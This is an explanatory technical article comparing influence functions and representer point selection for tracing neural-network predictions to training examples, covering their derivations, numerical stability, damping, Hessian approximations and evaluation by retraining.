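# Influence functions and representer values in deep networks: numerical stability and scope

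## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Data attribution traces a machine-learning model's predictions back to its training examples. An attribution method takes a trained model and one prediction, and scores every training example by its importance to that prediction. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose which data to keep, and work out why a model got a particular case wrong.

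Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. An influence score estimates how the loss or output on a test example would change if one training example were weighted slightly more or less. In 2018, Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed representer point selection (RPS) in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. RPS splits the network's output for a test example into one share per training example, called a representer value.

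Influence functions and representer point selection (RPS) can trace the same prediction to different training examples. Yeh and colleagues ran both on a network that classifies photographs of animals. For a picture of three grizzly bears, both methods returned similar-looking bears. For a picture of a rhinoceros, RPS returned elephants and zebras as the examples that lowered the rhinoceros score, which makes some sense because a classifier might confuse them with rhinos. Yeh and colleagues judged the images that influence functions returned for the rhinoceros to be of no use.

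The list that looks more sensible is not necessarily the better one. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that inspection by eye is subjective and unreliable, because visual similarity between two images does not fully capture how one affects the model's treatment of the other. The disagreement also does not show that either tool is broken. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which deals with methods that score parts of the input instead of training examples, argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods compute the same quantity. Influence functions and RPS compute different quantities, since an influence score estimates a change and a representer value is a share of an existing output.

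### Features, logits and the training objective

For both methods, it helps to split the network just before its last layer. The layers before the split form a feature map, which turns an input into a vector $f$, the last-layer features. The last layer is linear and multiplies $f$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce one number per class, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

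Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ (the matrix $W$ and the weights of the feature map) to lower a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective and describes its curvature.

The residual of an example is the derivative of its loss with respect to its logit. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the residual for the correct class is the predicted probability minus one. A predicted probability of 0.6 therefore gives a residual of −0.4, and 0.99 gives −0.01. Influence scores and representer values both contain the training example's residual as a factor, so both shrink when the network fits that example correctly and confidently.

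RPS also needs L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With $n$ training examples $z_i$, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\theta) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 ,$$

where the regularisation strength $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the objective is zero. RPS requires one for the last layer, and an optimiser can reach it cheaply by adjusting $W$ alone. The textbook derivation of influence functions requires more: a unique minimum, with the objective curving upward in every direction. Deep networks seldom oblige. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that early stopping and non-convex losses often leave a Hessian that has no inverse or has negative eigenvalues. Users therefore add damping, a positive constant on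 the Hessian's diagonal, before they invert it.

### Checking a score against retraining

The most direct test of an example's importance is to train the model again without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out effect of a training example $z_i$ on a test example $z_t$ as

$$L(z_t;\theta_{D\setminus z_i}) - L(z_t;\theta_D),$$

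where $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters after training on the full dataset $D$, and $\theta_{D\setminus z_i}$ for the parameters after training on everything except $z_i$. A positive value means that the test loss rises when the example goes, so the example was helping. To measure the effect for every example in a dataset of 50,000 takes 50,001 training runs, and more if training is random, because the effect of one example can easily drown in the variation between runs.

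Leave-one-out effects also miss redundancy. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) gives a simple case in which two neighbouring points hold a decision boundary in place. Removing either one barely moves the boundary, so each appears unimportant on its own, but removing both changes it completely.

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes many training examples at once, choosing those that a method ranks highest for a prediction, then retrains the model and measures how far the prediction moves. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, did this for two classifiers built on the language model BERT, one judging the sentiment of film reviews (the SST dataset) and the other judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). For each of 50 test cases, they deleted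 the top 50 or 500 training examples and recorded the average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class.

| Examples deleted | SST, 50 | SST, 500 | MNLI, 50 | MNLI, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Top by influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Top by RPS | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Nearest by last-layer features | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |

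The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset and the number of examples deleted. RPS does best of these methods on film reviews when 50 examples are deleted, but on MNLI, deleting its top 50 has less effect than deleting 50 at random. The random baseline has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so small differences mean little. Plain distance between feature vectors, which uses no gradients, is competitive with the other methods.

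Deletion tests check only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, draws on all of the scores. The experimenter picks $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. For a test example $z_t$, each of these models has an actual output $o(z_t;\theta_{S_j})$. The attribution method supplies a predicted output for the same subset, which is simply the sum of its scores $\tau_i$ for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

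$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{o(z_t;\theta_{S_j})\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

A value of 1 means the scores rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a value near 0 means they give no information about the order. Park and colleagues say that a good estimate requires 100 to 500 trained models. They also found that influence functions, which predict retraining well for linear models, did poorly on this measure for standard vision and language networks.

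All these measures treat retraining as the ground truth, which suits influence functions better than representer values. Hammoudeh and Lowd class influence functions, but not RPS, as estimators of the leave-one-out effect. A representer value can be an exact share of a logit and still poorly predict what happens when the example is removed from the training set. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally for separating the target quantity from the approximation used to estimate it, and adds that influence calculations, too, can in practice track something other than leave-one-out retraining.

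TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), is often compared with influence functions and representer values. It needs neither a Hessian nor a stationary point. It takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient at each of several checkpoints saved during training, then sums these products, weighted by the learning rate.

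### The claim that RPS is more stable

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) give the usual assessment of the two methods in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to explain language models. They call RPS "more numerically stable" than influence functions, because an influence score contains the gradient of a training example's loss, which training drives towards zero. The downside of RPS, they write, is that it depends only on the intermediate representation of the final layer, while influence functions use the entire model.

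On this account, there is a tradeoff between stability and scope. Whether the tradeoff exists depends on how both terms are defined, and "stable" has at least four meanings in this literature.

Yeh and colleagues use **numerical stability** to mean that scores do not collapse to zero, or to numbers too small for floating-point arithmetic to handle safely. Numerical analysts more often use the term to mean that rounding errors do not grow. Yeh and colleagues reported that for more than 30 percent of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, every training example had an influence score of zero. Madsen and colleagues cite this work for their claim, and its numerical comparison addresses only this kind of stability.

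**Stability to settings** means that the scores do not depend much on the method's own settings. For influence functions, the main one is damping. In one experiment in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), raising damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. A method with this weakness can return plausible scores at every setting, so checking for zeros will not reveal the problem. Tuning the setting also takes a lot of compute, because measuring the LDS requires retraining the model many times.

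**Stability across retraining** means that two networks trained on the same data, with different random seeds or a different order of examples, yield similar scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the data is enough to make influence functions and TracIn inconsistent. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe training as drawing one sample from a distribution of possible models, so they treat the data's effect on that distribution as the natural object of study. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) has a narrower aim. It fixes the initialisation and data order, and treats a score as a description of one run that need not carry over to another seed. Such scores are acceptable for explaining a decision by a network already in use, but not for cleaning a dataset for the next training run, which will produce a different network.

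**Stability across architectures** means that the scores stay about as accurate when the network gets deeper or wider. Wang and colleagues report that Basu and colleagues found larger errors in influence functions when the network is deep or is trained without weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that, with BERT, their algorithm for approximating the inverse Hessian became increasingly unstable as they included more layers. RPS always starts from the last-layer features, so adding layers does not lengthen the calculation. This makes it easy to run on a deep network, but not necessarily accurate.

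None of the four amounts to faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model works (Madsen and colleagues call this being "functionally-grounded"). For example, a method that ignores the test input and returns the training examples in the order they are stored on disk explains nothing, yet it is perfectly stable. Its scores never vanish, it has no settings, retraining does not change its ranking, and it works the same way for every architecture.

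Some methods can rank nearly the same training examples at the top for every target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each training sentence from the film reviews as its own test case and checked which training example each method ranked first. Distance between feature vectors ranked the sentence itself first every time. Influence functions and RPS did so in about 0.01 percent of cases, because some training examples had very large gradients and both methods ranked those at the top for any target. Karthikeyan and Søgaard object to this kind of test because deleting a neighbour can sometimes hurt a prediction more than deleting the example's own copy. A miss does prove little by itself, but a list that stays the same for every target cannot explain why two predictions differ. Their own experiments support this concern, since the methods whose scores changed least across retrained networks,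 including RPS, were the worst at detecting deliberately poisoned training data.

### Which parameters a score covers

The phrase "only the final layer" is also ambiguous. A score's formula can contain derivatives with respect to a set of parameters, or those parameters can affect the score only through the features used to compute it.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) writes both influence scores and representer values as loss terms multiplied by a similarity between the training and test examples. The two differ in how they measure that similarity. An influence score compares the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, adjusted by the inverse Hessian, while a representer value uses the dot product of the two examples' feature vectors.

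Every layer affects a representer value, because the lower layers produce the feature vectors used to compute it. But the formula has no term for how a training example changed those lower layers during training. Suppose one photograph of a tiger did much to teach an early layer to detect stripes, and the network now uses stripes to recognise zebras. If the tiger's feature vector is orthogonal to that of a zebra in the test set, the tiger's representer value for that zebra is zero, even though training without the photograph might have made the network worse at recognising zebras.

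The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of the output's gradients at those inputs, taken with respect to all parameters. The gradient of a logit with respect to its own last-layer weights is the last layer's input, $f$, so the similarity in a representer value is only the last layer's contribution to the NTK.

Influence functions can include those lower layers, but in practice they often do not. Wang and colleagues restricted one version to the last layer because the full Hessian would not fit in memory. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test sentence to cover BERT's top five layers, but less than a hundredth of a second for the last layer alone, and they used the last-layer version in their deletion test. Yeh and colleagues also froze all but the last layer for the rhinoceros comparison. Both methods differentiated the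 same layer there, so the wider scope of influence functions cannot explain why their results differed.

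## How an influence score is derived and computed

An influence score is derived the same way whether $\theta$ contains every weight in the network or only those of the last layer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by asking how the trained parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more.

### From reweighting to a score

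Write $J(\theta)$ for the training objective, including any penalty, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give the loss on training example $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimiser moves to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_i;\theta) \big\}.$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0 .$$

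Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ at $\hat\theta$. Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the direction of a gradient-descent step on $z_i$ alone. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set: the parameters move a long way in directions where the objective is flat, and very little where moving would raise the loss on other examples.

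The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss of a test example $z_t$, which is the influence score:

$$\mathcal I(z_i,z_t) = -\nabla L(z_t;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means extra weight on $z_i$ raises the test loss, so the example is harmful. Removing $z_i$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $-\mathcal I(z_i,z_t)/n$.

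A one-parameter model illustrates the approximation. It fits a single number $\theta$ to ten data points by minimising the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - x_i)^2$. The minimiser is the mean, and the Hessian is 1. If the mean is 5 and one of the points is 14, the formula predicts that removing that point lowers the mean by $(14-5)/10 = 0.9$. The mean actually falls by 1, from 5 to 4. The prediction is off because removing a tenth of the data is not a small perturbation, but the error would be negligible with 50,000 points.

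Koh and Liang also tested the score without the inverse Hessian, using logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. As a result, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, although many were in fact harmful.

### Influence on the loss and on the logit

The chain-rule step works for any differentiable output, so an influence score can also describe the change in a logit. Take a two-class network with a single logit $a$, and let $r$ be the residual. The gradient of each example's loss is then $r\nabla a$, which gives

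$$\text{influence on the logit} = -\,r_i\,\nabla a_t^\top H^{-1}\nabla a_i, \qquad \text{influence on the loss} = -\,r_t\,r_i\,\nabla a_t^\top H^{-1}\nabla a_i .$$

The influence on the test example's loss and the influence on its logit both contain the training example's residual, but only the influence on the loss also contains the test example's residual. If the network gives the correct test label a probability of 0.99, the test residual has a magnitude of 0.01, so the influence on the loss is a hundredth the size of the influence on the logit.

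With two classes, $r_t$ is the same for every training example, so it cannot change which examples have the largest scores for a given test case. With more classes, the gradient of the test loss combines the gradients of all the logits, each weighted by its own residual, which can also change the ranking. Representer values are shares of a logit, so they correspond more closely to influence on the logit than to influence on the loss.

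### Assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation sets the gradient to zero, which assumes that training reached a minimum. Engineers usually stop training a deep network before that point to save compute or avoid overfitting, but users of influence functions still evaluate the formula at the final parameters, $\theta_s$.

The derivation also inverts the Hessian $H$, which must be positive definite, meaning that the objective curves upward in every direction. In deep networks, the Hessian often fails this condition. A network with more parameters than training examples also generally has many minima, so it is unclear which one the parameters move to after reweighting.

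Computing an influence score also requires second derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks in ReLU networks. Koh and Liang examined a similar problem in a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and found that influence scores greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they computed the scores with a slightly smoothed loss, the correlation with actual retraining was 0.95.

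Finally, the derivation assumes that the perturbation is small. This is usually reasonable when removing one example from a large dataset, even in a deep network, but becomes less so as more examples are removed.

### Why inversion is unstable and what damping changes

Each eigenvector $u_k$ of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue $h_k$ is the curvature of the objective along that direction. The influence score is a sum over these directions:

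$$\mathcal I(z_i,z_t) = -\sum_k \frac{\big(u_k^\top \nabla L(z_t)\big)\big(u_k^\top \nabla L(z_i)\big)}{h_k}.$$

Dividing by $h_k$ gives flat directions a large weight. A curvature of 0.0001 multiplies a direction's contribution by 10,000. If the estimate of that curvature is off by up to 0.00005, the multiplier could be from about 6,700 to 20,000. When $h_k$ is negative, the multiplier changes sign. The formula then tracks a point that is a maximum along $u_k$, which gradient descent would move away from.

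Damping adds a positive constant, written $\delta$ here, to every eigenvalue, so that the multiplier becomes $1/(h_k+\delta)$.

| Curvature $h_k$ | Multiplier without damping | With $\delta = 0.001$ | With $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 |
| 0 | undefined | 1,000 | 100 |
| −0.005 | −200 | −250 | 200 |

Damping has almost no effect on steep directions and shrinks the contribution of flat ones. If no curvature is negative, the multiplier cannot exceed $1/\delta$. As the bottom row shows, too little damping can worsen the effect of negative curvature. For every multiplier to be positive, $\delta$ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue.

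### Solving for the score without the full Hessian

The Hessian $H$ of a network with a million parameters has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes at 32-bit precision. Influence calculations avoid forming this matrix and need only the inverse-Hessian-vector product $s = H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test loss or logit. A program can multiply $H$ by any vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes, by differentiating the gradient along that vector. Once it has found $s$ for a test example, it scores every training example by taking the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient.

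Conjugate gradient is an iterative method that finds $s$ by minimising $\tfrac12 s^\top H s - v^\top s$, whose minimum is at $Hs = v$ when $H$ is positive definite. An exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each iteration requires a pass through the entire training set, and the method works poorly with estimates from small random batches.

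LiSSA, the stochastic alternative that Koh and Liang found faster, does use small batches. It relies on the Neumann series, the matrix version of $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$. With damping, the update is

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha(\tilde H_k + \delta I)s_k + \alpha v,$$

where $\tilde H_k$ is the Hessian on a random batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. When the sequence settles, the last two terms cancel on average, so $(H+\delta I)s = v$. The steepest direction limits the step size, which makes progress in flat directions very slow. Koh and Liang used 5,000 iterations, averaged over ten repeats, for a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

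*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that cutting the series off after $N$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha N)$. With 5,000 iterations and a step size of 0.1, the extra damping is 0.002, so the user may be applying more damping than they chose.

A different approach is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. Leaving aside the penalty, the Hessian has two parts:

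$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j M_j^\top B_j M_j}_{G} \;+\; \frac1n\sum_j\sum_c r_{j,c}\,\nabla^2 a_{j,c}.$$

Here $M_j$ contains the gradients of example $j$'s logits with respect to the parameters, $B_j$ contains the second derivatives of its loss with respect to the logits, and $c$ runs over the classes. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps $G$ and drops the rest. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the logits, which is true of cross-entropy. The dropped part contains the residuals, so it is small when the network fits its training data well. Damped Gauss-Newton remains common. For example, both *LoRIF* (2026) and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) use it.

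$G$ is still too big to store for a large network. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates $G$ by ignoring the curvature between layers and assuming that, within each layer, the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices instead of one million by million matrix. EK-FAC improves on K-FAC by re-estimating the curvature along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors, but it does not correct the eigenvectors.

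Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how these shortcuts affect the LDS. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to compute it. More accurate curvature estimates generally gave a better LDS. The full Hessian and Gauss-Newton did best, followed by Gauss-Newton without the curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

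Switching to Gauss-Newton, which drops the second part of the Hessian, accounted for 72 percent of the total fall in LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC after 10 passes through the data, but 5 percent after 1,000 passes, when the residuals should be much smaller. Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not transfer to larger models. They discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value instead of using damping, so the experiment does not show how the methods compare with damping.

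Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine EK-FAC with the Neumann series in a method called ASTRA. Let $P$ be the EK-FAC estimate of $G+\delta I$. The update is

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha P^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\delta I)s_k - v\big].$$

If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha = 1$, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer. Further steps correct it, because the sequence can settle only where $(G+\delta I)s = v$ on average. Multiplying by $P^{-1}$ also evens out the curvature, so flat directions converge much faster than in LiSSA. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

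ASTRA can be much more accurate than EK-FAC. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, with the same damping and with scores averaged over several trained networks. Some of the poor results in earlier tests of influence functions may therefore come from inaccurate inversion rather than from the influence formula.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also calculated scores using only the directions of high curvature, and the LDS dropped substantially on two image datasets. This makes the damping hard to choose. Inversion is least reliable in flat directions, but these directions also carry much of the useful information, and heavy damping suppresses both the errors and the information.

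### What the damped score estimates

Damping changes what the score estimates. Adding $\delta$ to the Hessian's diagonal is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$ to the reweighted objective, which keeps the new parameters close to the current ones. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that influence functions in deep networks approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the result of retraining from scratch.

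Let $a_j(\theta)$ be the logits for training example $j$, and let $\ell_j$ be its loss as a function of those logits. The PBRF is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PBRF}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_j D_j\big(a_j(\theta),a_j(\theta_s)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon = 1/n$ represents removal of $z_i$. The function $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence, the part of a change in loss that a straight-line approximation misses:

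$$D_j(a,a') = \ell_j(a)-\ell_j(a')-\nabla \ell_j(a')^\top(a-a').$$

The Bregman divergence is zero when the logits stay the same and never negative when the loss is convex in the logits, so it penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training set. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising it has the same effect as training the network on its own predictions instead of the original labels. The PBRF therefore describes a network that fits $z_i$ less well while keeping its other predictions and parameters close to what they were. At $\epsilon = 0$ the minimum is at $\theta_s$, even if training stopped early.

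Bae and colleagues get from leave-one-out retraining to an influence score in five steps, each of which introduces a discrepancy:

- Warm start: train from $\theta_s$ instead of from the original initialisation. The two can end at different minima.
- Proximity: add the penalty for moving away from $\theta_s$, which comes from damping.
- Non-convergence: replace the training loss with the Bregman term. Otherwise, much of the change would come from extra training and not from the removal of $z_i$.
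- Linearisation: replace the network with a linear approximation around $\theta_s$, and the loss with a quadratic one.
- Solver error: use the approximate answer from LiSSA instead of the exact one.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" examines five sources of discrepancy between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining. It measured each by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data, using 20 randomly chosen examples per network. The models ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer. For logistic regression, all five discrepancies were very small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest, while linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller in most cases.

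Bae and colleagues also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. These are the correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from $\theta_s$ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

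Twenty deletions are too few to make any single retraining figure reliable, but the figures show no consistent relationship. The match with the PBRF is much closer, although the rank correlation is lower for some networks and only 0.52 for LeNet.

Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between influence scores and the results of retraining for a convolutional network. Their test was easier because the network had only 2,616 parameters, they retrained it from its existing parameters, and they removed the 100 examples with the largest scores, whose effects should be easier to detect than those of random examples.

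Basu and colleagues described influence functions in deep learning as "fragile" because the scores predicted the results of retraining so poorly. Bae and colleagues accept that an influence score in a deep network does not reliably predict what would happen if someone deleted one example and trained again from scratch, but they reply that the scores accurately estimate a different quantity. They argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require predicting the result of retraining. They also have a good reason not to treat retraining as the ideal in every case. If a network has not converged, retraining it from $\theta_s$ mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer.

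However, the PBRF contains the same damping constant as the score, so each value of $\delta$ defines a different target. More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so a score can match its PBRF more closely while moving further from the result of retraining. Differences in damping can also mislead people who compare algorithms. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradient, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping for each.

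ASTRA's linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.6 shows that influence scores can still predict some effects of retraining. Computing the LDS involves retraining with half the training set removed, and that experiment averaged the results over several random seeds. These conditions can reveal a small but consistent effect that is undetectable when one example is removed and the network is retrained once.

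### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by considering many nearby settings of the parameters instead of one. They define a probability distribution around the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_j L(z_j;\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

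Settings with a low training loss are more probable, and $\gamma$ controls how tightly the distribution clusters around $\theta^*$. The Bayesian influence of $z_i$ on an output $\phi$ is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as $z_i$ gains weight. That weight multiplies $L(z_i;\theta)$ inside the exponential, so differentiating the average gives a covariance:

$$\mathrm{BIF}_\gamma(z_i,\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(L(z_i;\theta),\,\phi(\theta)\big).$$

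If the training loss and the test loss tend to rise and fall together across nearby networks, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss.

The link to the damped influence score comes from a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$. Its covariance matrix is $(H_\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H_\Sigma = nH$ is the Hessian of the summed losses. Approximating the loss and the output as linear near $\theta^*$ then gives

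$$\mathrm{BIF}_\gamma(z_i,\phi) \approx -\nabla\phi^\top(H_\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_i),$$

which is the damped influence score, apart from a factor of $1/n$, with $\delta = \gamma/n$. Higher-order terms capture curvature in the loss and the output that the ordinary score leaves out. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the Laplace approximation is not valid for deep networks, so the two scores need not agree there.

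Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by taking noisy gradient steps around $\theta^*$ and recording the losses of the training and test examples along the way. On CIFAR-10, the resulting LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher on small datasets and slightly lower on large ones. For Pythia-14M, a small language model, it was lower than EK-FAC's, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

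EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the image network. On the largest language models Kreer and colleagues tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 test cases, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster because it skips EK-FAC's time-consuming preparation. The user must still choose $\gamma$, which, like damping, is part of the score's definition, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous understanding yet of how to set it.

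## How a representer value is derived and what it measures

Representer values and influence scores are both derived from the condition that the gradient is zero at the end of training. Influence functions differentiate this equation, whereas RPS only rearranges it to express the trained last-layer weights as a sum of contributions from the training examples. RPS therefore doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and its values describe the fitted layer rather than a hypothetical change to it.

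### From the representer theorem to a share of the logit

Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001) proved a general form of the classical representer theorem in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*. It covers models that are linear in a set of features and whose weights minimise a loss on the training predictions plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. With the optimal weights, the model's output for any input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, because any part of the weights orthogonal to every training example's features would increase the penalty without changing any training prediction.

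That theorem applies to a global minimum, which a deep network is unlikely to reach, and it does not specify the weights in the sum. Yeh and colleagues proved a version that requires only a stationary point and gives a formula for the weights.

Take the objective with the penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the last layer. The logits of training example $i$ are $Wf_i$. Let $r_i$ be the vector of its residuals, one per class. By the chain rule, the derivative of its loss with respect to $W$ is $r_i f_i^\top$. At a stationary point,

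$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i f_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i f_i^\top \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i = -\frac{r_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Multiplying by the test example's features $f_t$ gives its logits:

$$a_t = W f_t = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_t .$$

The representer value of example $i$ for class $c$ is $\alpha_{i,c}\,f_i^\top f_t$. Yeh and colleagues describe $\alpha_i$ as the example's resistance to shrinking the weights. The penalty pulls $W$ towards zero, the training losses oppose this, and $W$ ends up where the two balance.

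Suppose there are 50,000 training images and $\lambda$ is 0.001, so that $2\lambda n = 100$. If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the rhinoceros class for a training photograph of a rhinoceros, the photograph has a residual of −0.4 and a weight of 0.004. If the dot product of its features with those of the test image is 50, the photograph contributes 0.2 to the test image's rhinoceros logit.

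The proof holds for lower layers of any architecture, even if their gradients are not zero. However, the penalty must cover every parameter in the last layer. An unpenalized bias there adds a constant to the logit that can't be attributed to any training example.

Conventions differ between papers. Hammoudeh and Lowd use "representer value" for $\alpha_i$ alone. They also write the penalty with $\lambda/2$, which removes the 2 from the formula for $\alpha_i$, so a $\lambda$ copied from one convention to the other is off by a factor of two.

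### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its representer value is positive, which means it raises the class's logit, and inhibitory if the value is negative, which means it lowers the logit. The value is large in magnitude only if the training example has a large weight and its features align with the test example's.

Last-layer features usually come out of a ReLU, so neither they nor their dot products are negative, and the sign of a representer value depends only on the weight. In a network trained on labels with softmax and cross-entropy, the weight for a class is positive for training examples with that label and negative for all others. Yeh and colleagues observe that their excitatory images belong to the test image's class, while the inhibitory images look similar but belong to other classes. This pattern follows largely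 from the formula, so it is weak evidence that the method has found the right images.

The size of an inhibitory value is more informative. If the network gives an elephant photograph a rhinoceros probability of 0.1, the photograph has a positive residual for that class and therefore a negative weight. If the probability is near zero, so is the weight. The top-ranked inhibitory examples for the rhinoceros class are therefore images of other animals or objects that received a noticeable rhinoceros probability and that resemble the test image in the network's features.

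Yeh and colleagues used inhibitory examples to diagnose why their classifier mistook antelopes for deer. It got 15 of 181 antelope photographs wrong and labelled 12 of those as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among the top inhibitory examples. Each of the four shows antelopes but is labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or elephant. The researchers concluded that these labels had taught the network to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appear beside something larger, and they suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

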